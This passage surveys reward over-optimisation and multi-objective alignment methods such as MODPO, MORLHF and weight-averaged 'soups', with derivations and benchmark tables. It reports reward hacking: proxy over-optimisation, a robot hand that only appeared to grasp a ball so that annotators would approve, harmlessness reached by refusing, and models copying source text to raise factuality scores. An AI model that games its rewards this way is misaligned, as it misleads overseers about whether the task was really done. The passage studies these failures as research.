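Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall by itself. Some answers get high proxy scores by luck, so selecting for high proxy scores raises the gold score less than the proxy score. But the gold score still rises if the errors are normally distributed and independent of quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those on which the proxy was trained. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. An imperfect proxy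 doesn't always cause a fall, either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Optimising this proxy does no harm because it ranks answers perfectly, even though all its scores are wrong.

KL divergence was also a problematic axis in these experiments because PPO used far more of it than best-of-$n$ to reach the same gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how hard different methods have optimised.

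Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the peak gold reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Squaring the number of comparisons, from 600 to 360,000, multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.41. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, but both formulas imply steeply diminishing returns from more preference data.

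Over-optimisation also affects DPO, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 win rates in place of a gold reward and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also described DPO and similar methods. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), over-optimisation in these methods can occur before the first epoch ends.

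### Deriving multi-objective DPO

Zhou and colleagues' multi-objective DPO (MODPO) extends the DPO derivation to several attributes. With two attributes, let $h(x,y)$ and $s(x,y)$ be the true helpfulness and true harmlessness of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $w$ be the weight on helpfulness. The combined reward is $R = w\,h + (1-w)\,s$. As in MORLHF, the aim is to maximise the average of $R$ minus the usual KL penalty, which is $\beta$ times the divergence of the model $\pi$ from the SFT model.

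The best possible model has a closed form:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

The policy $\pi_w$ multiplies each of the SFT model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, and the partition function $Z(x)$ makes the results sum to one. Solving the formula for $R$ and substituting it into the objective shows why this policy is optimal. For each prompt, the objective becomes $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_w$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi_w$.

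Solving for $R$ gives

$$w\,h(x,y) + (1-w)\,s(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ is infeasible in practice because it is a sum over every possible answer, but helpfulness comparisons make it unnecessary. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that an annotator finds $y_1$ more helpful than $y_2$ depends only on $h(x,y_1) - h(x,y_2)$. If we solve the last equation for $h$ and subtract its values for the two answers, $\log Z(x)$ cancels because it depends only on the prompt, which both answers share.

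Training replaces $\pi_w$ with the model being trained and $s$ with a learned harmlessness score $\hat{s}$. Let $y^+$ be the answer labelled more helpful and $y^-$ the other one, and let $\Delta$ be how much more training has raised the log-probability of $y^+$ than that of $y^-$, relative to the SFT model. The loss for each pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{w}\Big[\beta\,\Delta - (1-w)\big(\hat{s}(x,y^+) - \hat{s}(x,y^-)\big)\Big]\right)$$

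where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The harmlessness term is called the margin. With $w = 1$ it disappears and the loss is ordinary DPO.

The margin changes how strongly each pair affects the model. With equal weights and no margin, the update from every pair is initially proportional to 0.5. If the more helpful answer is 2 points less harmless, the margin lowers this to 0.12, so training does little to promote that answer. If it is 2 points more harmless, the margin raises the value to 0.88.

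The formula divides by zero at $w = 0$, so for that case Zhou and colleagues get the harmlessness scores from a DPO model trained only on harmlessness comparisons. This model also serves as the $w = 0$ end of the front. In theory, MODPO and MORLHF have the same optimum, so any difference between their fronts must come from imperfect learned rewards, limited data or imperfect optimisation.

### The MODPO tests

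For the controlled test, Zhou and colleagues took 10,000 items from BeaverTails and two public reward models trained on the full dataset, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They treated the models' scores as the true rewards and used them to relabel the items. All methods started from a 7-billion-parameter reproduction of Alpaca. The researchers varied $w$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 and used two KL penalties, $\beta = 0.1$ and $0.5$. They plotted the fronts using a test split of about 500 items.

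They compared MODPO with MORLHF and three simpler baselines:

- DPO soups trains one DPO model per attribute and averages their weights, like the rewarded soups described earlier.
- DPO loss weighting trains a single model on both sets of labels and weights the two losses by $w$ and $1-w$.
- Best-of-$n$ samples from the SFT model and picks the answer with the highest combined score from learned reward models.

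DPO loss weighting, a seemingly natural way to combine two attributes, has a different optimum from MODPO because it averages the two preference probabilities, whereas MODPO averages the rewards. Suppose one answer scores 1 point higher than another on helpfulness and 2 points lower on harmlessness, with equal weights. The target for $\beta\Delta$ is −0.5 under MODPO and −0.30 under loss weighting. If the answer instead scores 6 points lower on harmlessness, MODPO's target falls to −2.5, but the target for loss weighting falls only to −0.55. A preference probability can't go below zero, so once an answer is far behind on one attribute, falling further behind has little effect on the target for loss weighting.

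Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* that the helpfulness and harmlessness labels favour different answers in 53.83% of BeaverTails pairs. They trained DPO soups and MODPO on equal-sized subsets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. The fronts of both methods moved inward as the share of conflicting pairs rose, and at 90% the front for DPO soups was close to the untrained SFT model. But removing conflicting pairs generally produced fronts that covered a narrower range of trade-offs.

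In Zhou and colleagues' controlled test, MODPO's front lay outside those of DPO soups and DPO loss weighting at both KL penalties, and it was at least as good as MORLHF's overall. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness, while MORLHF did slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that harmlessness is easy to learn with reinforcement learning because a model can achieve it by refusing to answer.

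The comparison with MORLHF also depends on KL divergence, the third axis. At $\beta = 0.1$, the two methods were equally efficient at gaining reward for a given divergence. At $\beta = 0.5$, MODPO had a clearer lead in reward, but it also moved somewhat further from the SFT model, so part of that lead may come from a looser constraint.

For best-of-$n$, the researchers chose $n$ to match MODPO's average divergence, which gave $n = 64$ at $\beta = 0.5$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a match would have required an impractically large $n$, so they stopped at 128, which left best-of-$n$ with a smaller KL budget than MODPO. Even where the budgets matched, Gao and colleagues' results suggest that equal divergence doesn't mean equal optimisation.

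The difference in compute was clearer. Training one model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with MORLHF; for a front of six models, the totals were roughly 24 and 83. The MODPO figures exclude the harmlessness model, which needs training only once for the whole front.

The choice of checkpoints makes all these fronts somewhat optimistic. Plotting only the results on a front, as Zhou and colleagues did, introduces the selection noise discussed in the previous section. It also means using the true reward models, which a developer wouldn't have, to pick the checkpoints. Any checkpoint that had passed its peak and become worse on both attributes dropped out of the figure, but a developer with only learned rewards might have released it. The plotted fronts show the best trade-offs each method reached during training, which may be better than those it would deliver in practice.

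### When the scorer is a judge or a training reward

Zhou and colleagues also trained on the original human labels, for which no true reward was available. They compared MODPO with MORLHF at $\beta = 0.1$, using the win rates described earlier. GPT-4 judged harmlessness, but its content policy ruled out judging the helpfulness of answers to harmful prompts, so they used GPT-3.5 for helpfulness. They instructed it to ignore any harm and consider only whether the answer addressed the question. MODPO again had the better front, as in the controlled test, but the axes now show win rates from two different AI judges, and an error in either could move the points.

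Another task was to write long answers to questions using Wikipedia passages. Zhou and colleagues paired an overall preference score with relevance, factuality or completeness, and used four weightings. Here the reward models used in training also scored the results. Best-of-$n$ scored far higher than the other methods because it picks the answer those models score highest. The researchers called it an "unfair oracle" and moved its results to an appendix.

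The same objection applies in part to the methods left in the main figure. MORLHF trained directly against both of the scorers used in each plot. MODPO used one of them for its margin but learned overall preference from the comparisons. MODPO still beat MORLHF, which suggests that MORLHF was optimising poorly, much as PPO did in the sentiment test. The result doesn't show that MODPO's answers were better by any independent standard.

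In sample answers, some models copied passages from the source text when factuality or completeness had most of the weight. Copying raises both scores because it avoids invented facts and leaves little out, but it gives an extract to a reader who wanted an explanation. When Zhou and colleagues tested three attributes at once, they dropped completeness from one experiment because copying improved it together with factuality, which left little trade-off to study.

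### A test with a computable front

Known rewards make the axes reliable, but even the MODPO test doesn't show how close any method came to the best attainable front. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, used a problem small enough for them to compute the true front. Prompts $x$ and answers $y$ are just numbers between 0 and 1, and the rewards are simple formulas. They tested two pairs of rewards:

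| | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | $e^x + \sqrt{y} - y$ | $-\sin x - y^2$ |
| Set B | $(x+y)^2$ | $\log\frac{1+x}{1+y}$ |

They sampled preference labels from these rewards and trained a small network with DPO on four datasets. Two datasets used labels from one reward each, one kept only the pairs on which both labels agreed, and one used labels from a weighted sum of the rewards. All four models missed large parts of the true front. A constrained search, which maximised the first reward while keeping the second above a threshold, came close to it. The researchers' own method, MOPO, also came close. It applies the same idea but learns from preference labels alone, maximising how often people would prefer the model's answers on one attribute while keeping the others above a minimum.

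The formulas only partly support Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that methods based on a single combined reward, including MODPO, can't recover the whole front. In set A, for any given prompt, the first reward is highest at $y = 0.25$ and the second at $y = 0$, and the answers between the two make up the front. Each weighting has exactly one best answer in that range, which moves smoothly from 0 to 0.25 as the weight on the first reward rises. Equal weights select about 0.15. Sweeping the weights, as in MODPO, could therefore reach the entire front, but a dataset labelled with one weighting misses most of it because it represents only one trade-off.

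The objection is stronger in set B. If each prompt must have one fixed answer, every answer from 0 to 1 is on the front, but a weighted sum always selects 0 or 1. The front has the kind of dent described in the previous section, and choosing randomly between 0 and 1 fills it. For the prompt $x = 0.5$, the answer $y = 0.5$ scores (1, 0), while a coin flip between 0 and 1 averages (1.25, 0.06), which is better on both rewards. Constrained search has an advantage here only if the answers must be deterministic.

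The constrained search also used the reward formulas directly, while the DPO models were trained only on sampled labels, so MOPO's result is the fairer comparison. An appendix proves that averaging the weights of separately trained models can miss the optimum. The proof doesn't apply to MODPO, which trains a separate model for each weighting of the rewards, although the appendix lists it among the methods affected.

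### What a declared truth leaves out

All these tests assume that the rewards declared true are the right goal. Gao and colleagues point out that real training adds another gap, between the labels people give and what they want. They cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Annotators approved, so a reward model that matched their labels perfectly would have scored the robot highly. A controlled test that treated those scores as the true rewards would not detect this failure.

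Proxy and gold models may also resemble each other more than either resembles a person. Both are usually language models with similar training, and Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to real settings. If both models overrate confident-sounding answers, a language model can score well on both by giving such answers, so the test would understate the danger of over-optimisation.

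Some controlled tests add noise to the labels to make them more like human ones. Aouad and colleagues sampled labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed about a third of them, and the peak gold reward still followed roughly the same curve. But that noise is random, so its effect averages out as the data grows. If most annotators prefer longer answers regardless of quality, that bias doesn't average out, and the reward model learns it more reliably from more comparisons.

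Human evaluation has so far covered little of this. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, people comparing summaries directly preferred DPO's to PPO's 58% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Both results concern an overall choice between two summaries, not separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues used no human evaluators. They acknowledge that people may not combine attributes by a weighted sum, although both MODPO and MORLHF assume that they do.

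## Interpolating weights between models trained on different rewards

MODPO and MORLHF need a separate training run for every set of preference weights. The rewarded soups of Rame and colleagues need only one run per reward, because averaging the trained models' parameters produces the trade-offs in between.

### The recipe and its two hypotheses

The recipe begins with one SFT model and a list of rewards $R_1, \dots, R_N$. For each reward, a developer runs ordinary RLHF from that same SFT model and changes nothing but the reward. The result is $N$ specialists. Write $\theta_i$ for all the weights of specialist $i$, the long list of numbers that training adjusts. A soup is the average of these lists, entry by entry:

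$$\theta_\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \theta_i$$

The mixing coefficients $\lambda_i$ are non-negative and sum to one. A developer can set them equal to a user's preference weights, or try several mixtures on validation prompts and keep the one that scores best for that user. Neither option needs more training. The soup is a single model of the original size, so running it takes no more compute than running one specialist.

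It isn't obvious that this should work. A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, and averaging networks that were trained from scratch generally fails. Rame and colleagues therefore state two working hypotheses. Let $R_k(\theta)$ be the average score of the model $\theta$ under reward $k$. The first hypothesis, linear mode connectivity, is that for every reward and every mixture

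$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

The right-hand side is the average score from routing prompts to the specialists at random, in proportions $\lambda_i$. On a plot with two rewards, those scores form the straight line between the two specialists. Matching them is a modest requirement, and a soup that fell below the line would have little advantage over random routing except cheaper hosting.

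The second hypothesis is much stronger. It says that the set of all soups

$$\Big\{\textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i \lambda_i = 1\Big\}$$

is a Pareto coverage set, meaning that for every point on the Pareto front it contains a model with those scores. Suppose two specialists score (0, 4) and (4, 0) and their equal-parts soup scores (2.2, 2.2). The soup beats random routing, which averages (2, 2), so it satisfies the first hypothesis. If MORLHF can train a model that scores (3, 3), the second hypothesis is false.

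### The LLaMA experiments

Rame and colleagues tested both hypotheses on LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023, after tuning it to follow instructions. They trained it with PPO and low-rank adapters (LoRA), which keep the original weights frozen and add a small set of trainable weights. The tasks were summarising Reuters news, summarising Reddit posts, answering technical questions from Stack Exchange, writing film reviews and acting as a helpful assistant. All scores came from public reward models.

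In every two-reward plot, the soups' curve lay above the straight line, so for any random routing between the specialists, some soup was better. The curve also passed through the point that MORLHF reached when trained on the plain average of the two rewards. These plots don't quite test the first hypothesis as stated, because the curve can lie above the line even if the equal-parts soup scores lower than equal-parts routing on one reward.

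For the two summarisation tasks, the researchers also trained MORLHF at a range of weightings and compared whole fronts. They measured hypervolume as the area between the front and an ideal point beyond it, so lower is better.

| Task | Rewarded soups | MORLHF |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |

The soups left about 8% more area uncovered than MORLHF on news and about 1% less on Reddit. Without knowing how much results vary between repeated runs, we can't tell from the small Reddit gap which method is better. The soups clearly required less training, since MORLHF needed many more than two runs to match their average reward over all possible preferences.

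The choice of reward models limits what we can learn from these results about conflicting attributes. Only the summarisation tasks used rewards for clearly different attributes, completeness and factual accuracy. The other tasks used reward models from the OpenAssistant project, which differed in architecture and training but all scored whether an answer was adequate. A front drawn from two such models shows how well a soup scores on two measures of roughly the same attribute. The four-reward test, in which the researchers averaged four assistant specialists in equal parts, also involved no real conflict between attributes. It produced a balanced model, which is encouraging for scaling but is a single point.

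Even the summarisation axes need careful interpretation, because the factual accuracy reward may partly favour saying less. A vaguer summary has fewer claims to get wrong. For one news story, the completeness specialist's summary included that vigilante mobs in Malawi were killing suspected vampires and that the UN and the US embassy had declared no-go zones. The factual accuracy specialist's summary included only that vigilante violence had caused panic and death. The soups in between gradually dropped details as the accuracy specialist's share rose. The summaries were also very short, at 16 to 32 tokens.

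### Why averaging works when the specialists stay close

Close to the starting model, a smooth reward looks like a quadratic hill. In the simplest version of Rame and colleagues' theory, reward $i$ peaks at its own specialist and falls with the squared distance from it:

$$R_i(\theta) = R_i(\theta_i) - \eta_i \lVert \theta - \theta_i \rVert^2$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the steepness of the hill. Such a hill is concave, so its height at an average of two places is at least the average of the two heights, which is the first hypothesis. The second follows too. Setting the derivative of the weighted sum $\sum_i \mu_i R_i$ to zero, where $\mu_i$ are the preference weights, gives the best model:

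$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i \eta_i \theta_i}{\sum_i \mu_i \eta_i}$$

This is a soup, but its coefficients usually differ from the preference weights. If the second reward is four times as steep as the first, a user who values both equally needs 20% of the first specialist and 80% of the second.

In a more realistic version, the steepness also varies from one weight of the network to the next. Each weight then has its own ideal proportion, and a soup must use one proportion for all of them. Let $M$ be the largest ratio between the two rewards' steepnesses at any single weight. Suppose that each specialist scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other, and that the user values both equally. Rame and colleagues' bound on how far the best soup falls short of the best model then simplifies to

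$$\left(\frac{M-1}{2(M+1)}\right)^2$$

The equal-parts soup scores 0.75 for every $M$, compared with 0.5 for random routing. No model can score above 0.78 if $M = 2$ or above 0.92 if $M = 10$. Soups can therefore score well above the straight line and still fall well short of the front.

The argument assumes that each specialist has reached a maximum of its own reward, but RLHF runs usually stop early and include a KL penalty. It also depends on the specialists' weights staying close together. Starting from the same pretrained model helps with this, and interpolation still worked in Rame and colleagues' tests when training was twice as long.

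Opposed rewards are a greater danger, because they pull the specialists' weights apart and tend to differ in steepness. The researchers saw signs of this in image tasks. In image captioning, training on the METEOR metric made the other metrics worse, and MORLHF beat the soups. In image generation, soups of models trained on two similar aesthetic rewards beat MORLHF, but results deteriorated when the researchers added a reward for a "not safe for work" score that conflicted with image quality. They acknowledge that fully antagonistic rewards would probably give worse results. Alignment fronts are most useful for such pairs, including helpfulness and harmlessness.

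### What "Pareto-optimal" means for a soup

A true front is defined only for a fixed training procedure, and nobody knows where it lies. Rame and colleagues therefore use MORLHF as the reference, with the same starting model, data, algorithm and settings. A soup is Pareto-optimal in this sense if it does about as well as a MORLHF model trained the same way.

MORLHF is also an imperfect reference. On image generation, the soups' front lay outside MORLHF's, so MORLHF had not found the true front. The researchers suspect that averaging cancels some of the random variation between runs. In captioning, adding a MORLHF model to the soup as a third ingredient moved the front outward. Soups of the two specialists alone had missed attainable trade-offs, and the researchers acknowledge that the second hypothesis therefore did not hold strictly. Lee and colleagues make the related objection that no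 training run optimises a soup's intermediate trade-offs, which come from a combination rule instead.

If a front made of soups sags in the middle, the attributes may conflict, or the averaging may have failed. A single MORLHF run at equal reward weights can help tell these apart. If it lands well outside the front, averaging caused at least part of the sag.

### Training the ingredients on mixed rewards

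Later methods each blame a different part of the recipe. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, fault the specialists, because training on one reward ignores what happens to the others. They illustrate this with a "model" that has only two weights, $x$ and $y$, and two rewards:

$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2 - (y-1)^2 \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2 - 4(y+1)^2$$

The specialists are at (1, 1) and (3, −1). For a user who values both rewards equally, the best model is at (2, −0.6), but averaging the specialists equally gives a model at (2, 0). Bone Soups instead trains one ingredient on 60% of $r_1$ and 40% of $r_2$, and the other on the reverse. These ingredients are closer together, and their average almost exactly matches the best model.

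| Choice | Position | Average of the two rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Random routing between specialists | (1, 1) or (3, −1) | −7.00 |
| Plain soup, equal parts | (2, 0) | −3.50 |
| Plain soup, best proportions (29% and 71%) | (2.43, −0.43) | −2.86 |
| Bone Soups, equal parts | (2, −0.58) | −2.60 |
| Best model | (2, −0.6) | −2.60 |

About 70% of the plain soup's shortfall in this example comes from using the preference weights as mixing coefficients, and disappears with the right coefficients. Rame and colleagues' method already allows a developer to choose the coefficients on validation prompts, and a front drawn from all the soups would include the better one. Averaging single-reward specialists cannot remove the remaining shortfall of 0.26, which arises because $r_2$ differs in steepness between $x$ and $y$.

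In the full method, each ingredient model is trained on a reward that puts weight $\beta$ on one attribute and splits the rest among the others. The value of $\beta$ is chosen from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 using short trial runs. The mixing coefficients are then set so that combining the ingredients' reward weights with them gives the user's preference weights. With $\beta = 0.7$, a user who wants 70% helpfulness gets the first model unmixed. A user who wants only helpfulness gets 1.75 times the first model's parameters minus 0.75 times the second's, which extrapolates beyond both models.

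Xie and colleagues measured hypervolume in the usual way, so higher is better. They used Llama-2-7B for the first three rows below and T5-large, a much smaller model, for the long answers.

| Task and attributes | Plain soups | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Assistant, helpfulness and humour | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Reddit summaries, faithfulness and overall preference | 0.61 | 1.12 |
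| Long answers, factuality and relevance | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Long answers, completeness and relevance | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Long answers, factuality and completeness | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The gains are consistent, but they may not all come from better ingredients. Bone Soups ends by enlarging the merged model's total change from the SFT model by 10% to 50%. Moving further from the SFT model usually raises scores on the training rewards, and a plot without a KL axis doesn't show the extra distance. The new coefficients do matter, because merging the mixed-reward ingredients with the preference weights as coefficients gave worse results for long answers than a plain soup on the factuality and completeness pair, and only slightly better results on the other two pairs.

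In the same experiments, plain soups clearly failed when factuality, relevance and completeness were the three simultaneous attributes. MORLHF's front dominated the plain soups' front, and Bone Soups' front dominated MORLHF's.

### Removing training pairs on which the values disagree

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Soup*, trace the trouble to the preference data. In many training pairs the more helpful answer is the less harmless one, so a helpfulness specialist and a harmlessness specialist learn opposite lessons and drift apart. Their remedy is to filter the data before training. For each pair, reward models score how far the chosen answer leads the rejected one on each value, in standard deviations. If those leads are $g_1, \dots, g_n$, the pair's consistency is

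$$\text{VC} = \frac{\sum_j g_j}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\sum_j g_j^2}}$$

Leads of (1, 1) give a consistency of 1, leads of (1, 0) give 0.71, and leads of (1, −0.5) give 0.32. With two values, a threshold of 0.7 therefore keeps roughly the pairs in which the chosen answer is no worse on either value. DPO then trains one specialist per value on the remaining pairs, and the method averages their weights as usual.

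Xu and colleagues support this with a bound. Averaging two specialists in proportions $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ adds at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(1-\lambda)\,L\,\lVert \theta_1 - \theta_2 \rVert^2$$

to the average of their losses, where $L$ limits how sharply the loss can curve. Halving the distance between the specialists cuts this ceiling to a quarter, and filtering did bring the specialists much closer together. But the bound describes the worst case, in which a ridge of high loss separates them. In Rame and colleagues' quadratic hills the same term has the opposite sign, and averaging helps. Closeness also has a cost. Two identical specialists would merge without any loss and offer no trade-offs at all, and Xu and colleagues found that stricter filtering made their fronts shorter as it moved them outward.

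Their test with three values, on Llama-2-7B, produced the following reward scores.

| Model | Helpful | Harmless | Honest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −0.27 | −0.52 | −3.24 | −1.34 |
| Helpfulness specialist | 2.37 | −2.56 | −6.53 | −2.24 |
| Harmlessness specialist | −1.62 | 1.12 | −14.39 | −4.96 |
| Honesty specialist | 1.46 | −0.85 | 3.80 | 1.47 |
| Plain soup | 1.28 | −1.38 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
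| VC-Soup | 2.62 | 0.11 | 4.44 | 2.39 |

The honesty specialist beats the plain soup on all three values, so a developer who trained three models and averaged them would have done better to keep only that specialist. A single score can also hide a regression. The soup's average score is 1.5 points above the starting model's, but its harmlessness is 0.9 points lower.

This is strong evidence that soups can break down, though not that they usually do. The plain soup was a baseline in a paper about a competing method, and the test had only 200 prompts. The starting model also seems to have had no instruction tuning, because it responded to a sample question about robbing a neighbour by inventing a news report. Specialists that must learn both to answer questions and to satisfy a reward may end up with weights further apart than those of Rame and colleagues' specialists.

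Filtering alone accounts for much of VC-Soup's gain. In a test with two values, the plain soup scored 1.62 on helpfulness and −0.01 on harmlessness. The helpfulness specialist trained on filtered pairs scored 2.10 and 0.12, so it dominated the plain soup without any averaging. Averaging it with the filtered harmlessness specialist raised the scores to 2.20 and 0.57.

### Changing the mixture by prompt and layer

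A plain soup uses the same proportions for every prompt. Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Soups*, argue that this lowers reward, since a request for a recipe can safely use more of the helpfulness specialist than a question about weapons. To estimate the loss, they tried many mixtures on each prompt and kept whichever scored best for a given set of preference weights. This raised the weighted reward by up to 13.1% on BeaverTails, 19.3% on an assistant task and 24.7% on summaries, compared with using the preference weights as coefficients.

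Those figures overstate what a better mixing rule could gain. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers to each prompt is a form of best-of-$n$, which raises the score even when no mixture is predictably better than another. On BeaverTails, the gain was still 6.4% when all the weight was on helpfulness, even though the helpfulness specialist alone should have been the right choice.

Evolutionary Soups keeps the specialists as separate adapters on one frozen model. At each layer, a small gating network sets how much each adapter contributes, based on the model's internal state. Kong and colleagues found good gates by evolutionary search. They kept a population of 20 or 40 gates, created variants by recombination and random changes, scored them on fresh prompts, and retained those that added most to the hypervolume. A user's preference weights then select one gate from the final population.

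The table shows results averaged over a range of preference weights, with all rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1. The worst shortfall is the Tchebycheff measure described earlier, where lower is better.

| Task | Weighted sum, plain soups | Weighted sum, Evolutionary Soups | Worst shortfall, plain soups | Worst shortfall, Evolutionary Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.750 | 0.776 | 0.190 | 0.135 |
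| Summaries | 0.665 | 0.730 | 0.200 | 0.159 |
| Assistant | 0.701 | 0.732 | 0.169 | 0.149 |

The weighted sum rose by 3–10% and the worst shortfall fell by 12–29%. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because it could use the best gate for each preference while the plain soups had to use the preference weights as coefficients. Training and scoring also used the same reward models.

The BeaverTails results are another reason for caution about plain soups. For a user who values helpfulness and safety equally, the plain soup scored 0.517. Random routing would have scored at least 0.486, because each specialist scored at least 0.96 on its own attribute and rescaled scores can't be negative. The soup therefore beat random routing by at most about 0.03, whereas the quadratic theory predicts an advantage of about 0.25. With 40% of the weight on helpfulness and 60% on safety, the soup scored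 0.555, while the safety specialist alone would have scored at least 0.576.

The benefit of the layer-by-layer gates seems to depend on the model. On BeaverTails with Llama-2-7B, replacing them with one set of proportions per prompt cut the hypervolume from 0.807 to 0.654. With Qwen2-7B, the hypervolume fell only from 0.888 to 0.871.

The method is also less efficient than the original recipe. Training the specialists for all three tasks took 152 GPU hours, and combining them into plain soups added none. The evolutionary search added 350 hours, for a total of 502, compared with 944 for MORLHF. All the adapters must also stay in memory and run together to generate an answer, whereas a plain soup runs as a single model.

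## Benchmark comparisons of alignment methods by their fronts

Bone Soups, VC-Soup and Evolutionary Soups each beat plain soups in their own papers. These results are weak evidence on their own, because the people who designed each method also chose its rivals and settings. By late 2026, though, several groups had run similar experiments on overlapping sets of methods, so we can compare their rankings.

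### The usual experiment

Most of these experiments start from Llama-2-7B. The training prompts come from BeaverTails, HH-RLHF, or Reddit posts to summarize. HH-RLHF has about 160,000 prompts, each with two answers that annotators compared for helpfulness or harmlessness. Researchers train models with each method, generate answers at about eleven settings of the preference weights, and plot the average scores.

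The studies often use the same attribute models too. Lee and colleagues, *UC-MOA* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) and *Beyond Compromise* all scored assistant answers with the same two GPT-2 reward models and the same humour classifier. This makes their results easier to compare, but any quirks in those models affect all three studies. For example, the humour classifier's bias towards short replies could explain part of any agreement between their results.

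### One model for the whole front

MORLHF needs a training run for every weighting, and soups need one for every attribute. Four other methods train a single model that takes the weights as an input.

Rewards-in-Context (RiC) fine-tunes a model on existing answers, with each answer's scores stated in its prompt, and then on the model's own best-scoring answers. The user then converts preference weights into target scores and writes them in the prompt.

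Panacea puts the preference weights inside the network, as scaling factors in every layer's low-rank adapters. During training it samples these weights from a fixed distribution, so one run covers many trade-offs.

MO-ODPO puts the reward weights in the prompt. The model writes two answers to each training prompt, the weighted reward determines which is better, and a DPO update trains the model on that preference.

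MAESTRO, which Lee and colleagues introduced in October 2026, also states the weights in the prompt (for example, "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful") and adds a short description of each attribute. It trains with PPO on the weighted reward. What is new is how it chooses the weights to train on. They come from a Dirichlet distribution, which for two attributes has parameters $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. Setting both to 1 makes every weighting equally likely, setting both to 5 favours balanced weightings, and setting both to 0.5 favours extreme ones. MAESTRO starts at 1 and adjusts the parameters before each training step:

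$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\, e^{-\eta\, g_i}$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size, and $g_i$ estimates how much the average weighted score would rise if $\alpha_i$ rose. If the model scores badly when attribute $i$ has most of the weight, $g_i$ is negative, so $\alpha_i$ grows and training uses those weightings more often. The estimate is noisy because it comes from only eight answers per step. It uses each score's approximate rank among the eight, which stops an attribute with a wider range from dominating.

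Some weightings may score badly because no attainable model does better there, so extra training on them is wasted. In practice, the rule did at least as well as three fixed distributions on HH-RLHF. The balanced distribution was the best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness, so a developer choosing a fixed distribution in advance could easily have picked a poor one.

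Training on one pair of attributes also helped the model follow weights stated for the other pair. When Lee and colleagues named the untrained pair in the prompt, the model still traced most of a front, and its scores spanned a range four to five times as wide as the SFT model's with the same prompts.

### The MAESTRO comparison

The table gives mean hypervolumes over five seeds, with standard deviations. The first two columns use BeaverTails, and the costs are for harmlessness and helpfulness.

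| Method | Harmless–helpful | Humour–helpful | Reddit summaries | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 ± 0.22 | 8.87 ± 0.28 | 1.48 ± 0.11 | 8.95 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 ± 0.11 | 6.98 ± 0.37 | 1.47 ± 0.03 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 ± 0.08 | 5.54 ± 0.14 | 0.92 ± 0.02 | 18.53 |
| Panacea | 7.72 ± 0.32 | 4.46 ± 0.09 | 0.79 ± 0.02 | 20.37 |
| RiC | 6.60 ± 0.22 | 4.55 ± 0.49 | 1.32 ± 0.04 | 20.12 |
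| MORLHF | – | – | – | 101.94 |

MAESTRO's lead is clear on both BeaverTails tasks but negligible on summaries. On BeaverTails, it also had the highest score for the worst-served preference, which its training rule is designed to improve. For harmlessness and helpfulness, that score was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for Bone Soups. Bone Soups scored highest on this measure for summaries.

The results also show that Bone Soups' advantage doesn't depend entirely on its final step, in which Xie and colleagues enlarged the merged model's difference from the SFT model. Lee and colleagues left that step out because the released code tunes it on data that overlaps with the training set. Bone Soups still beat plain soups by 8% to 59%.

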